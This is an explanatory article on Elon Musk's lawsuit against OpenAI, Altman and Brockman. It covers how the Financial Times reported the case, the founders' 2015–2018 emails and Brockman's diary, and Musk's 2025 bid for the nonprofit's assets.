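# Financial Times reporting on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

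## The lawsuit and how the Financial Times covered it

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over whether the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the right to turn a charity into a business. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped found OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. In May 2026 a federal judge in Oakland, California, dismissed the two claims that had reached trial, because Musk had brought them too late. The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper, covered the dispute from the first filing to the verdict. For most of that time it had a commercial agreement with OpenAI.

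### OpenAI before the lawsuit

Eleven people founded OpenAI in December 2015, among them Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever. They set it up as a nonprofit research lab that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and would share its models and code. Musk and the other backers pledged US$1bn, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Teodora Groza quotes the founding commitment that the technology would benefit the public and not "the private gain of any person". Fear of a rival was also a motive. The FT columnist John Thornhill wrote in *Elon Musk may yet hold OpenAI to account — unlike its board* (March 2024) that Google's dominance of the field and the possible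 existential risks of AGI had alarmed Musk.

Donations did not cover the cost of the research, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. Verfassungsblog explains that outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, while the nonprofit kept all the governance rights. Microsoft invested $13bn between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that made the for-profit a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The restructuring gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a fixed share of the corporation.

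Musk had resigned from the board in February 2018, publicly citing a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. The FT's first report on the case, which ran in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk sues OpenAI over ‘benefit to humanity’ concerns* (2024), attributed his exit to disagreements with Altman over the direction of research. After three weeks of evidence about who wanted to control the lab, the FT's *Elon Musk loses case against OpenAI after two hours of jury deliberations* (May 2026) called the split a "power struggle".

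In 2023 Musk launched xAI, a for-profit AI company that competes with OpenAI and makes the chatbot Grok. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this at trial, telling the jury that Musk was suing because he had not got his way at OpenAI and now had a competing product to promote.

### From state court to federal trial

Musk filed his first suit on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco's Superior Court, for breach of contract. His lawyers relied on what they called a founding agreement, under which OpenAI would make a major breakthrough in AI freely available to the public. They also argued that Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's technology short of AGI, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already reached AGI. They wanted the court to rule on whether it had, because they considered OpenAI's board "ill-equipped" to decide. OpenAI maintained that it had not yet reached AGI, and according to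 the Irish Times text, models like GPT-4 still produced errors and fabrications.

OpenAI formally replied within two weeks. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*, reported that the company feared the suit was a ruse to get at its proprietary technology. OpenAI also argued in a blog post that Musk had supported a for-profit and had wanted to merge the lab into Tesla.

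Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024. On 5 August he sued again in the federal court for Northern California, with a complaint that described a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed", according to the Irish Examiner's *Musk sues OpenAI in renewed claims*. The second suit was broader than the first, and the court spent much of 2025 narrowing it. Musk had asked for an order to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case ran, but in February 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. In April OpenAI countersued, accusing him of bad-faith tactics to slow it down, and California's attorney general declined to join Musk's side. On 1 May the judge dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed. She later refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial, in a ruling that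 drew heavily on Brockman's private diary, according to Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*, a newsletter piece openly hostile to Musk.

The case kept changing until the trial began. In early April 2026, Musk told the court that any damages should go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him, and that he wanted Altman off the board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". On the eve of jury selection, Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, still listed fraud among the claims. By opening statements, only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained, according to The Next Web. Even with fraud included, the trial would have covered only part of what Musk had pleaded in August 2024, because the judge had expedited some issues on the ground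 that a quick answer was in the public interest.

### What Musk had to prove

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts had created such a trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. According to Fortune (2026), the alleged breach was the nonprofit board's loss of sole control over the for-profit.

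OpenAI disputed the first step. Its lawyer William Savitt told the jury there was "no record" of the promises Musk said he had received. The disagreement over the second step was narrower than the slogans suggested. In the Financial Times' *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman ‘stole a charity’ in OpenAI trial testimony* (April 2026), Musk accepts a commercial arm that funds the nonprofit but objects to one that takes "the vast majority of the value" away from it. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum with a gift shop, which may sell things to support the museum but may not sell the Picasso and keep the money. The comparison helps Musk only if the jury agrees that what made OpenAI valuable belonged to the nonprofit. Most of OpenAI's value came after 2019, from research that Microsoft funded.

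Groza expected Musk to lose for a different reason. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had both approved the conversion, and she thought a district court was unlikely to contradict them. That is a fair prediction, but it does not settle the question of the trust, since a regulator can approve a new corporate structure without deciding what Musk was told as a donor in 2015.

Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has gained at another's expense and is legally required to repay the gain. Musk's side pointed to personal fortunes, above all Brockman's $30bn stake in OpenAI. They also sought up to $134bn, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. His economics expert reached that total by counting whatever OpenAI and Microsoft had built with the donations as wrongful gain, up to $109bn for OpenAI and $25bn for Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers remarked in March 2026 that the claim rested on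 "numbers out of the air", but she let the expert testify.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Microsoft denied this and played down its influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told the FT in the week of the first suit that "Microsoft does not control OpenAI".

Musk's claims were subject to statutes of limitations, which set how long a plaintiff has to sue. Local News Matters gave the periods as two, three or four years depending on the claim, with the longest for charitable trust. Four years before the federal filing was 5 August 2020, well after Musk had left OpenAI and its for-profit had opened. The period normally starts only when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, that he had a claim, so the dispute was over what Musk knew and when. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put liability and the statute of limitations into a first phase and left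 damages for a second, which the case never reached. The jury was advisory, so its verdict guided the judge but did not bind her.

### News, analysis and one early column

The FT's coverage follows the court calendar. It reported the first suit on 1 March 2024 and published Thornhill's column about a week later. In February 2025, after Musk made an unsolicited bid for OpenAI, it reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, a story relayed by Fortune (2025). During the trial it published reports on the main witnesses, including *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* and *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (both May 2026). Just before the verdict, it published a longer analysis, *The fate of OpenAI’s $1tn IPO will be decided in an Oakland jury room*.

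The FT writes for investors, and by 2026 it was treating the lawsuit largely as an obstacle to OpenAI's stock-market listing, as that last headline suggests. In the first sentence of its verdict report, the FT described the ruling as "clearing a path" to the listing. The Irish Times headline in March 2024 had been about benefit to humanity.

Thornhill's column dates from that earlier moment. He thought the suit was legally weak, calling the plaintiff "conflicted" and the legal arguments "tenuous", and likening parts of the 35-page complaint to "a letter from a jilted lover". Yet he thought Musk had a strong moral case. If a lab could grow up under charitable status and then become a for-profit enterprise, he argued, all start-ups would do the same. He also argued that OpenAI's board had shown it could not supervise the company alone when it fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within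 days. Regulators were looking at Microsoft's tie-up as a competition matter, and the promised US AI Safety Institute seemed to Thornhill to be making no progress, leaving the lawsuit as the remaining check on OpenAI. He concluded that forcing more transparency on the company was a public service, whatever Musk's motives.

He was right about the transparency, although it came only with the second suit. Discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, brought out the founders' emails and Brockman's diary. His point about start-ups is less convincing. Musk supplied much of the early funding, but his gifts were tiny beside Microsoft's $13bn. Being a charity probably helped OpenAI less by providing cheap capital than by earning the trust of donors and researchers, which an ordinary software company would struggle to do.

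The column circulates in two versions. Today in the Markets reposted it in full under the title given above, while the news digest OODA Loop carried its opening as *Elon Musk’s lawsuit may lay bare the inner workings of OpenAI board*. Investors including Singapore's Temasek are "clamouring to jump on board" in the repost but only "considering backing it" in the digest. An edit after publication would explain the different title and wording.

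Two law professors were more sceptical in the FT's May 2026 analysis. Jill Horwitz of Northwestern University agreed that serious legal issues were at stake, but said two multibillionaires fighting over power and money had obscured the public interest that the law is meant to protect. The trial did expose OpenAI, but much of what it revealed was the character of the people involved, which is a problem for Thornhill's hopes. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley doubted that the judge would remove Altman or undo the restructuring even if Musk won, since she would then have to find a new leader and supervise the change herself. He also thought Musk's early attempts to take control of the lab, or to merge it with Tesla, undermined his main argument.

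### The licence

On 29 April 2024, two months after the first suit and three months before the second, the FT and OpenAI announced a licensing agreement. OpenAI confirmed it on its site in *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT can show users attributed summaries, quotations and links from FT articles, and the two companies planned to develop AI products for FT readers together. The FT is also a paying customer of OpenAI, having bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for all its staff. Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI*, for the trade title Press Gazette, that the deal covers current articles and the use of the archive for training.

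The two articles of March 2024 were published before the licence, so there was no agreement to disclose. The trial reports were published two years after it. Their English texts on the FT's Chinese edition do not mention the agreement, but they also omit the reporters' names, which ft.com normally prints. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the original reports disclosed the agreement.

The FT reported on Brockman's $30bn stake, Altman's holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI, and testimony from former colleagues that Altman had misled them, so its coverage does not read like the work of a paper protecting a business partner. Readers should still know about the licence, and that The New York Times, another prominent source on the verdict, has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

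### Contract or trust, $38mn or $44mn

The FT's wording is imprecise on one legal point. Its verdict report says Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman "breached their contract with him", but several paragraphs later it correctly identifies the dismissed claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The analysis published just before the verdict is similarly inconsistent. It describes the charitable trust question accurately, then in the next paragraph refers to Microsoft abetting a "breach of contract". The phrase may be left over from the state suit that Musk withdrew in 2024, which was based on contract.

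Damages for breach of contract go to the injured party, but a charitable trust exists to protect a purpose, so Musk could ask for $134bn to go to OpenAI's own foundation without contradicting his claim.

Sources differ on the filing deadline. The FT reported a four-year limit for Musk's claims generally, while Local News Matters reported four years for the charitable trust claim and less for the rest. *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (Ars Technica, 2026), drawing on The New York Times, gave the limit as three years.

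The FT put Musk's contributions to OpenAI at $44mn in its March 2024 articles and at $38mn in 2026. The higher figure comes from Musk's state complaint, which said he contributed more than $44mn between 2016 and 2020. The lower figure was used at trial, including by Musk's own lawyer. In April 2026 the FT broke it down into $25mn in donations and $12.5mn in rent, a total of $37.5mn. The 2024 articles don't break down the $44mn, so the difference of about $6mn remains unexplained, and $38mn is the better number to use.

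The FT reported in its verdict story that Musk gave the $38mn before he left in 2018, but his side maintained that his donations continued until 14 September 2020. The later date helped their case because it fell just inside the four-year limit, and because they could argue that Musk would have stopped giving if he had known his charity was being looted.

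## Emails, messages and diaries from OpenAI's early years

Musk's claims depended on what OpenAI's founders told one another years before he sued, and much of it survives in writing. They negotiated by email and text message between 2015 and 2018, and Brockman typed notes of calls and meetings into a private diary. These records became public in five batches.

### How the records came out

OpenAI was the first to release emails, publishing a few of Musk's in a blog post on 5 March 2024, five days after his first suit. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that in them Musk had pressed OpenAI to raise billions and had agreed that it could become less open. OpenAI also wrote that it had raised less than $45mn from Musk and more than $90mn from other donors. Although those totals make Musk a minority backer overall, he was not one in 2017.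 According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that November that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash. The figure is plausible, since his family office put his gifts for 2016 and 2017 at $31.4mn, and OpenAI's tax returns for those years show revenue of about $46mn.

In November 2024 Musk's lawyers responded by filing their own selection of emails with the court. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlighted the other founders' doubts about Altman, which OpenAI had left out in March. In December OpenAI (2024) published a longer selection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as a timeline with the company's commentary. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of Brockman's deposition and diary. Chat GPT Is Eating the World published excerpts from these in *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026),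 and OpenAI responded with fuller extracts from the diary. Trial exhibits began to appear on 29 April, and The Verge described each of those released in the first three days in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The parties chose the first three batches. The court forced the release of the last two, but lawyers still decided which documents to attach to a motion or put to a witness. Neither side had much reason to publish dull or ambiguous material, and phone calls left no record unless somebody, usually Brockman, took notes. Redactions also vary from copy to copy. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a February 2018 message to Musk from his associate Shivon Zilis, then quotes the same message from another court file with two passages blacked out.

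### Founding plans, 2015 and 2016

Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk thought it "probably worth a conversation".

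A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology, five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied "Agree on all". In October Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk wrote back that governance was "critical", because he did not want to fund something that later went the wrong way.

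OpenAI's legal form was unsettled from the start. On 20 November 2015 Altman described a Delaware nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, and Musk objected: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI opened its December 2024 timeline with this email, under a heading that Musk had "questioned" the nonprofit. But the trial exhibits include another email from November 2015 in which Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a standalone tax-exempt charity. He mentioned a recent call with Brockman, which probably dates the email to 22 November or soon after. If so, Musk suggested a company and then, within days, a charity, and OpenAI published only the first proposal.

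Musk also compromised on openness. In January 2016 he forwarded the others a warning that publishing AI research freely could be dangerous. OpenAI hid the sender's name when it released the exchange, but a trial exhibit identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Sutskever answered that as OpenAI got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". Musk replied "Yup". The reply matters because Musk later said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. By December 2016 he doubted the second condition too, telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

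### The 2017 talks on a for-profit

The cost of computing put pressure on OpenAI's nonprofit structure. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". The next day Brockman met Musk and texted a summary to Zilis, who advised OpenAI and carried messages between Musk and the other founders. Musk had told Brockman that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Within ten days Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI become a for-profit in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project.

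OpenAI is therefore right that Musk backed a for-profit in principle. The dispute was over who would run it. On 28 August Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted answered. The two men would accept his control if he put in the hours, but wanted an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. That month he also told Jared Birchall, who manages his family office, to keep withholding his usual $5mn quarterly donation.

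Musk's gifts were already connected to questions of money and control. The Financial Times quoted a text that Sutskever sent Brockman in August: "At least we're getting our Teslas!" He then asked whether a Model 3 would make Brockman accept "massively unfavorable terms". The newspaper presented the cars, worth $262,400, as part of Musk's efforts to win over his co-founders, but Musk had offered them in July, before the hardest bargaining began, to thank the team for what it had achieved. The text is good evidence that Sutskever disliked the terms and could joke about the cars, but weaker evidence of what Musk meant by them.

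The proposed ownership table exists in more than one version. The Financial Times reported a split shown in court that gave Musk 55 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever presumably 7.5 per cent each. The table that Birchall forwarded to Musk in September, which The Verge lists as Exhibit 153, gives Musk 51.20 per cent and the other three 11.01 per cent each. Birchall described it as the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". The two sets of figures probably come from different stages of the negotiations, with the FT's closer to what Musk wanted. When Brockman and Sutskever sent him a table for approval that month, he answered that they were "pushing too hard". OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the co-founders had objected to the 55 per cent split, which is consistent with this reading, though their own proposal in Exhibit 153 still gave Musk a majority.

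On the night of 12 September Musk set out his plan for the board. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members and his influence fell to 25 per cent. OpenAI quoted only the first half of that sentence in its commentary, though it reproduced the whole email underneath. Three days later Birchall registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., for Musk. In a text to Zilis about setting it up, Musk called it the "OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya".

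Musk's lawyers quoted just as selectively. In a court filing, they said he insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the call notes, in which Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He added that he would not shut the nonprofit down and that it should exist "in some form". This is similar to OpenAI's structure today, although nobody on the call discussed how much of the value the nonprofit would keep.

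### The email of 20 September 2017

The talks collapsed over an email headed "Honest Thoughts", from Sutskever and Brockman to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want it, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them otherwise. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create. It therefore made no sense to them to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

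They also criticised Altman, saying they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function". In machine learning, the term means the quantity a system minimises; here it meant what he was really after. They asked why he cared so much about being chief executive, whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation", and how it connected to his political goals.

In its countersuit, OpenAI (2025) pleaded that the founders had "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". They did refuse, but late, since the email shows that Brockman and Sutskever had been about to sign the day before. In it, they admitted that they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world" and explained that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" guide them. They did fear one person controlling AGI, and said so in writing,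 but the prospect of getting rich had also influenced them for some weeks.

The Financial Times used only the email's passage about Altman, which Musk's lawyer had cited while cross-examining him. Its readers learned of the founders' fears about Musk mainly from what Altman and Brockman told the jury in 2026. The email is better evidence of those fears, because its writers were addressing Musk directly and still hoped to work with him.

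Musk answered within ten minutes that they could leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop providing "free funding for you to create a startup" until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Brockman's diary

Brockman's diary gave Musk's side its most quotable line: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates it to September 2017, while Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) gives only the year. September fits the context because the bargaining with Musk was evidently still going on. In the same passage, Brockman wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their freedom to choose and "the economics". The FT does not quote the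 line in its trial reports on Musk, Zilis and Altman or in its analysis before the verdict.

Tom's Hardware, a technology site, noted that OpenAI had accepted the diary as genuine but had not addressed this passage in its rebuttal. The Information described the passage as part of Brockman's thinking about different paths for OpenAI. In his deposition, Brockman said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "definitely mattered" to him. He and Sutskever had already admitted to Musk in the September email that money was influencing them. The passage shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but it has no bearing on whether he deceived a donor.

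Brockman's diary entry for 6 November 2017 matters more. By then he and Sutskever had concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", their shorthand for a public benefit corporation, and he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also noted "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", reasoning that this would turn out to be false if they went ahead with the b-corp a few months later. He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

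Musk's lawyers read these lines as a confession. OpenAI says Musk was asking the two men to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, including two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit, and that Brockman was explaining to himself why they should not accept. The wording of the note about commitment favours OpenAI. Roytburg prints it as "[He] cannot say" and reports that Brockman and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. But Brockman's sentence has no subject, and it continues "don't wanna say that we're committed", so it is a note about what he and Sutskever should avoid telling Musk.

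Brockman's prediction about Musk's story is much harder to explain away. He expected Musk to accuse them of being dishonest about still wanting a for-profit without him, and thought the accusation would be correct. OpenAI says they had told Musk and his staff about this preference. Musk certainly knew in July. Whether he still knew in November, after hearing that they wanted to carry on as a nonprofit, depends on conversations with Zilis that OpenAI describes but does not document.

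### Nine scenarios, most of them at Tesla

After the talks failed, Musk turned to Tesla. The Financial Times report on Zilis's testimony focused on messages in which she helped him plan an AI lab there. In late 2017 she sketched an event to announce that Tesla was building a lab to rival Google's, and in early 2018 she listed nine scenarios for reaching AGI, most of them centred on Tesla. In one, Altman would run AI at Tesla, and in another Musk would poach Hassabis for the same job. Musk's offers to the founders included a Tesla board seat for Altman and making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary.

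These records are damaging for Musk. Tesla is a listed company, and in the September email Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him that its duty to maximise shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. Someone who thought OpenAI had to be a charity would hardly have tried to move its work to Tesla. But a list of options is weak evidence of intentions, especially when an aide wrote it, and the plan was never carried out. Zilis reported in February 2018 that the founders thought Musk was "an incredible human being" who had not done his homework on AI.

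The FT appears to misdate a message in which Musk tells Zilis that OpenAI has little chance if he focuses on Tesla's AI. The FT places it in late 2017, but The Verge lists an almost identical sentence in an exchange from February 2018, which also contains the messages about Hassabis that PC Gamer dates to the 16th. If it is the same message, Musk wrote it as he was leaving OpenAI's board. In that exchange, Zilis asked whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing". Musk said yes and added that he would try to hire three or four of its people.

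The FT mostly chose records about control for these four trial reports: the ownership split, the cars, the Tesla plans and Altman's wish to be chief executive. It left out Musk's ultimatum of 20 September and the diary entry of 6 November. The selection follows what lawyers and witnesses discussed on the days the FT covered, but it gives readers more of the documents supporting OpenAI's defence than of those supporting Musk's claim.

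### Did anyone promise Musk a nonprofit?

Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that it was hard to see how Musk had been defrauded without "an explicit promise" never to create a for-profit subsidiary. He doubted that any such email existed, and none has appeared in the records released so far. Musk's lawyers had discovery and a strong incentive to produce a written promise, so its absence is good evidence that there wasn't one.

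On 22 September 2017, two days after the ultimatum, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to give "a guarantee that they won't go off doing something else". Later that day she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it". OpenAI left both messages out of its December 2024 timeline. The messages are the best documents Musk has, but they relay the assurances second-hand. The guarantee concerned the two men staying at OpenAI, and nobody said how long it would remain a nonprofit.

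On 31 January 2018, less than three months after the diary entry, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also urged more work on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and thought OpenAI was on course to solve the problem, at least in outline, within three years. He did not promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but he was much warmer towards the nonprofit than he had been in private, though he also told Musk that investors were keener than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

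Judge Gonzalez Rogers also found the record inconclusive. At a February 2025 hearing, she asked why Musk had given so much without a written contract. His lawyer said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", and she replied that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that a month later she called the emails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". She sent the case to trial in January 2026, citing a September 2017 email from Zilis in letting the fraud claim proceed. Brockman later testified that he had never made Musk any such commitment (Xu, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

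Musk gave most of the $38mn too early to have relied on what Zilis told him in September 2017. By Birchall's tally, his contributions had reached $31.4mn by that August, before any of these assurances, and his support in later years was mainly rent. For the earlier gifts, he has to rely on the founding documents and the 2015 plans, which describe a nonprofit without promising that it would never own a business.

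OpenAI's case also has a gap, because it has published nothing from 2017 or 2018 in which Musk approves a for-profit that he would not control. But Altman did email Musk the terms of the planned for-profit on 31 August 2018, warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Zilis forwarded the email the same day to Birchall, who called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to reconcile with the story of a noble cause.

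## The $97.4bn bid and what the nonprofit was worth

On 10 February 2025 Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375bn for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI was raising money at the time and had to satisfy two state attorneys general that its charity would get a fair price for whatever control it gave up in the restructuring. Six days earlier, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had heard Musk's request to block the restructuring, but she had not yet ruled.

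### What Musk's group offered to buy

The FT's report on the bid, published in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk-led consortium offers $100bn to take control of OpenAI* (2025), explained that the nonprofit's assets included its controlling stake in the for-profit. Musk's group therefore did not need to buy out Microsoft or any other investor. For $97.4bn, it would have gained control of a company in talks to raise money at a $260bn valuation.

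The bidders were xAI and several investment firms, including Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital and 8VC. Ari Emanuel, who runs the entertainment group Endeavor, also took part. Fortune (2025) reported that August on an OpenAI court filing that said Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter.

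Altman turned the offer down on X the same day and proposed to buy Twitter for $9.74bn, a tenth of Musk's figure. Musk's lawyers then said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios headline of 13 February that OpenAI (2025) cited in its counterclaims. The board formally and unanimously refused the next day (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). It called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition" in a statement quoted in The Vibes' *OpenAI Rejects US$97.4 Billion Bid from Elon Musk-Led Consortium* (2025).

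### How a refused offer could still raise the price

Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, told the FT that OpenAI did not have to sell, because a nonprofit's obligation is to pursue its mission. But the offer could make the restructuring more expensive even if the board never considered accepting it.

The nonprofit controlled the for-profit and was entitled to any profits above the investors' caps. Under the plan OpenAI was considering, the nonprofit would swap its economic rights for shares in a new public benefit corporation, and its control would shrink or end. A charity may not transfer property to private owners for less than it is worth, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its offices, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object if the nonprofit received too little. The FT described setting a fair value for the nonprofit as one of the main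 barriers to the change.

People with knowledge of the talks told the FT that OpenAI had discussed a figure of about $30bn for the nonprofit. At a valuation of $260bn, that is about 12 per cent of the company, while Musk's offer equals about 37 per cent. Giving the nonprofit more shares would leave a smaller proportion for Microsoft, other investors and staff. After 10 February, anyone defending $30bn would have to explain to the attorneys general why a charity should accept less than a third of what a named group had offered in writing.

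Toberoff had already asked both attorneys general in January to force OpenAI to auction the nonprofit's interest. When he announced the bid, he said his group would match or beat any higher offer. OpenAI's lawyers complained in their counterclaims that he was artificially raising the minimum valuation of the nonprofit.

The attorneys general did not have to accept $97.4bn as the nonprofit's value, since an offer is good evidence of value only if the bidder can pay. The price was also for full control, and the nonprofit might keep some of that control.

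The FT added that a higher valuation would mean a bigger payout for Musk, whose early donation "would be returned many times over". This misdescribes the bid, because a donor has no share in a charity and the proceeds of a sale would have stayed with the nonprofit. The description better fits the damages claim that Musk's side later made, which grew with the value of the nonprofit's stake.

### Special voting rights

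On 18 February the FT, citing people with direct knowledge of the discussions, reported that Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI had made no firm decision, according to the Reuters summary in The Star's *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025).

A hostile bidder normally bypasses a company's board and buys shares directly from its shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk could only ask the board. The restructuring would remove that protection by turning the business into a corporation with ordinary shares, and a rich enough bidder could then buy a majority of the votes and replace the directors. Special voting rights would prevent this by letting the nonprofit outvote the other shareholders even if it owned a minority of the shares. Fortune (2025) compared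 the idea to Zuckerberg's arrangement at Meta.

The FT also mentioned a poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy extra shares at a discount, diluting a hostile bidder's holding. Kowatek's *OpenAI board considers special voting powers to prevent Elon Musk takeover* noted that Twitter's board adopted one against Musk in April 2022, then agreed to sell to him ten days later. A poison pill works only while the board wants to resist, whereas special voting rights would also let their holder decide who sits on the board.

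The FT noted that the voting rights could also answer Musk's complaint that OpenAI had left its mission behind. They had a financial advantage too, because OpenAI would owe the nonprofit less if the nonprofit kept control, and a bid for full control would be a poorer guide to the amount.

### Protection for the charity, or a sham

Toberoff said the charity had to be "fairly compensated for what its leadership is taking away from it". On this view, OpenAI's managers were setting the price of an asset that they and their investors stood to gain from, and an outside bid was a useful check on them. Musk's condition for withdrawing the bid is consistent with this view, since the charity would not need a better price if it kept what it had. But a sale would have left the charity with cash and put OpenAI's technology under the control of xAI, a commercial rival, and a group of private investors.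 That is hard to reconcile with Musk's argument in the lawsuit that the technology should serve the public.

OpenAI called the bid a sham and countersued Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025. Its filing described the offer as the latest stage of a campaign that began after Musk failed to gain control of the lab in 2017 and 2018. OpenAI said that the offer letter included no evidence of financing and that the bidders had not examined the business. They claimed to have based the price partly on financial projections, which OpenAI had never shown them. OpenAI said the bid had forced it to spend money on legal and financial advice, confused investors during a competitive funding round and worried employees who remembered the mass dismissals at Twitter.

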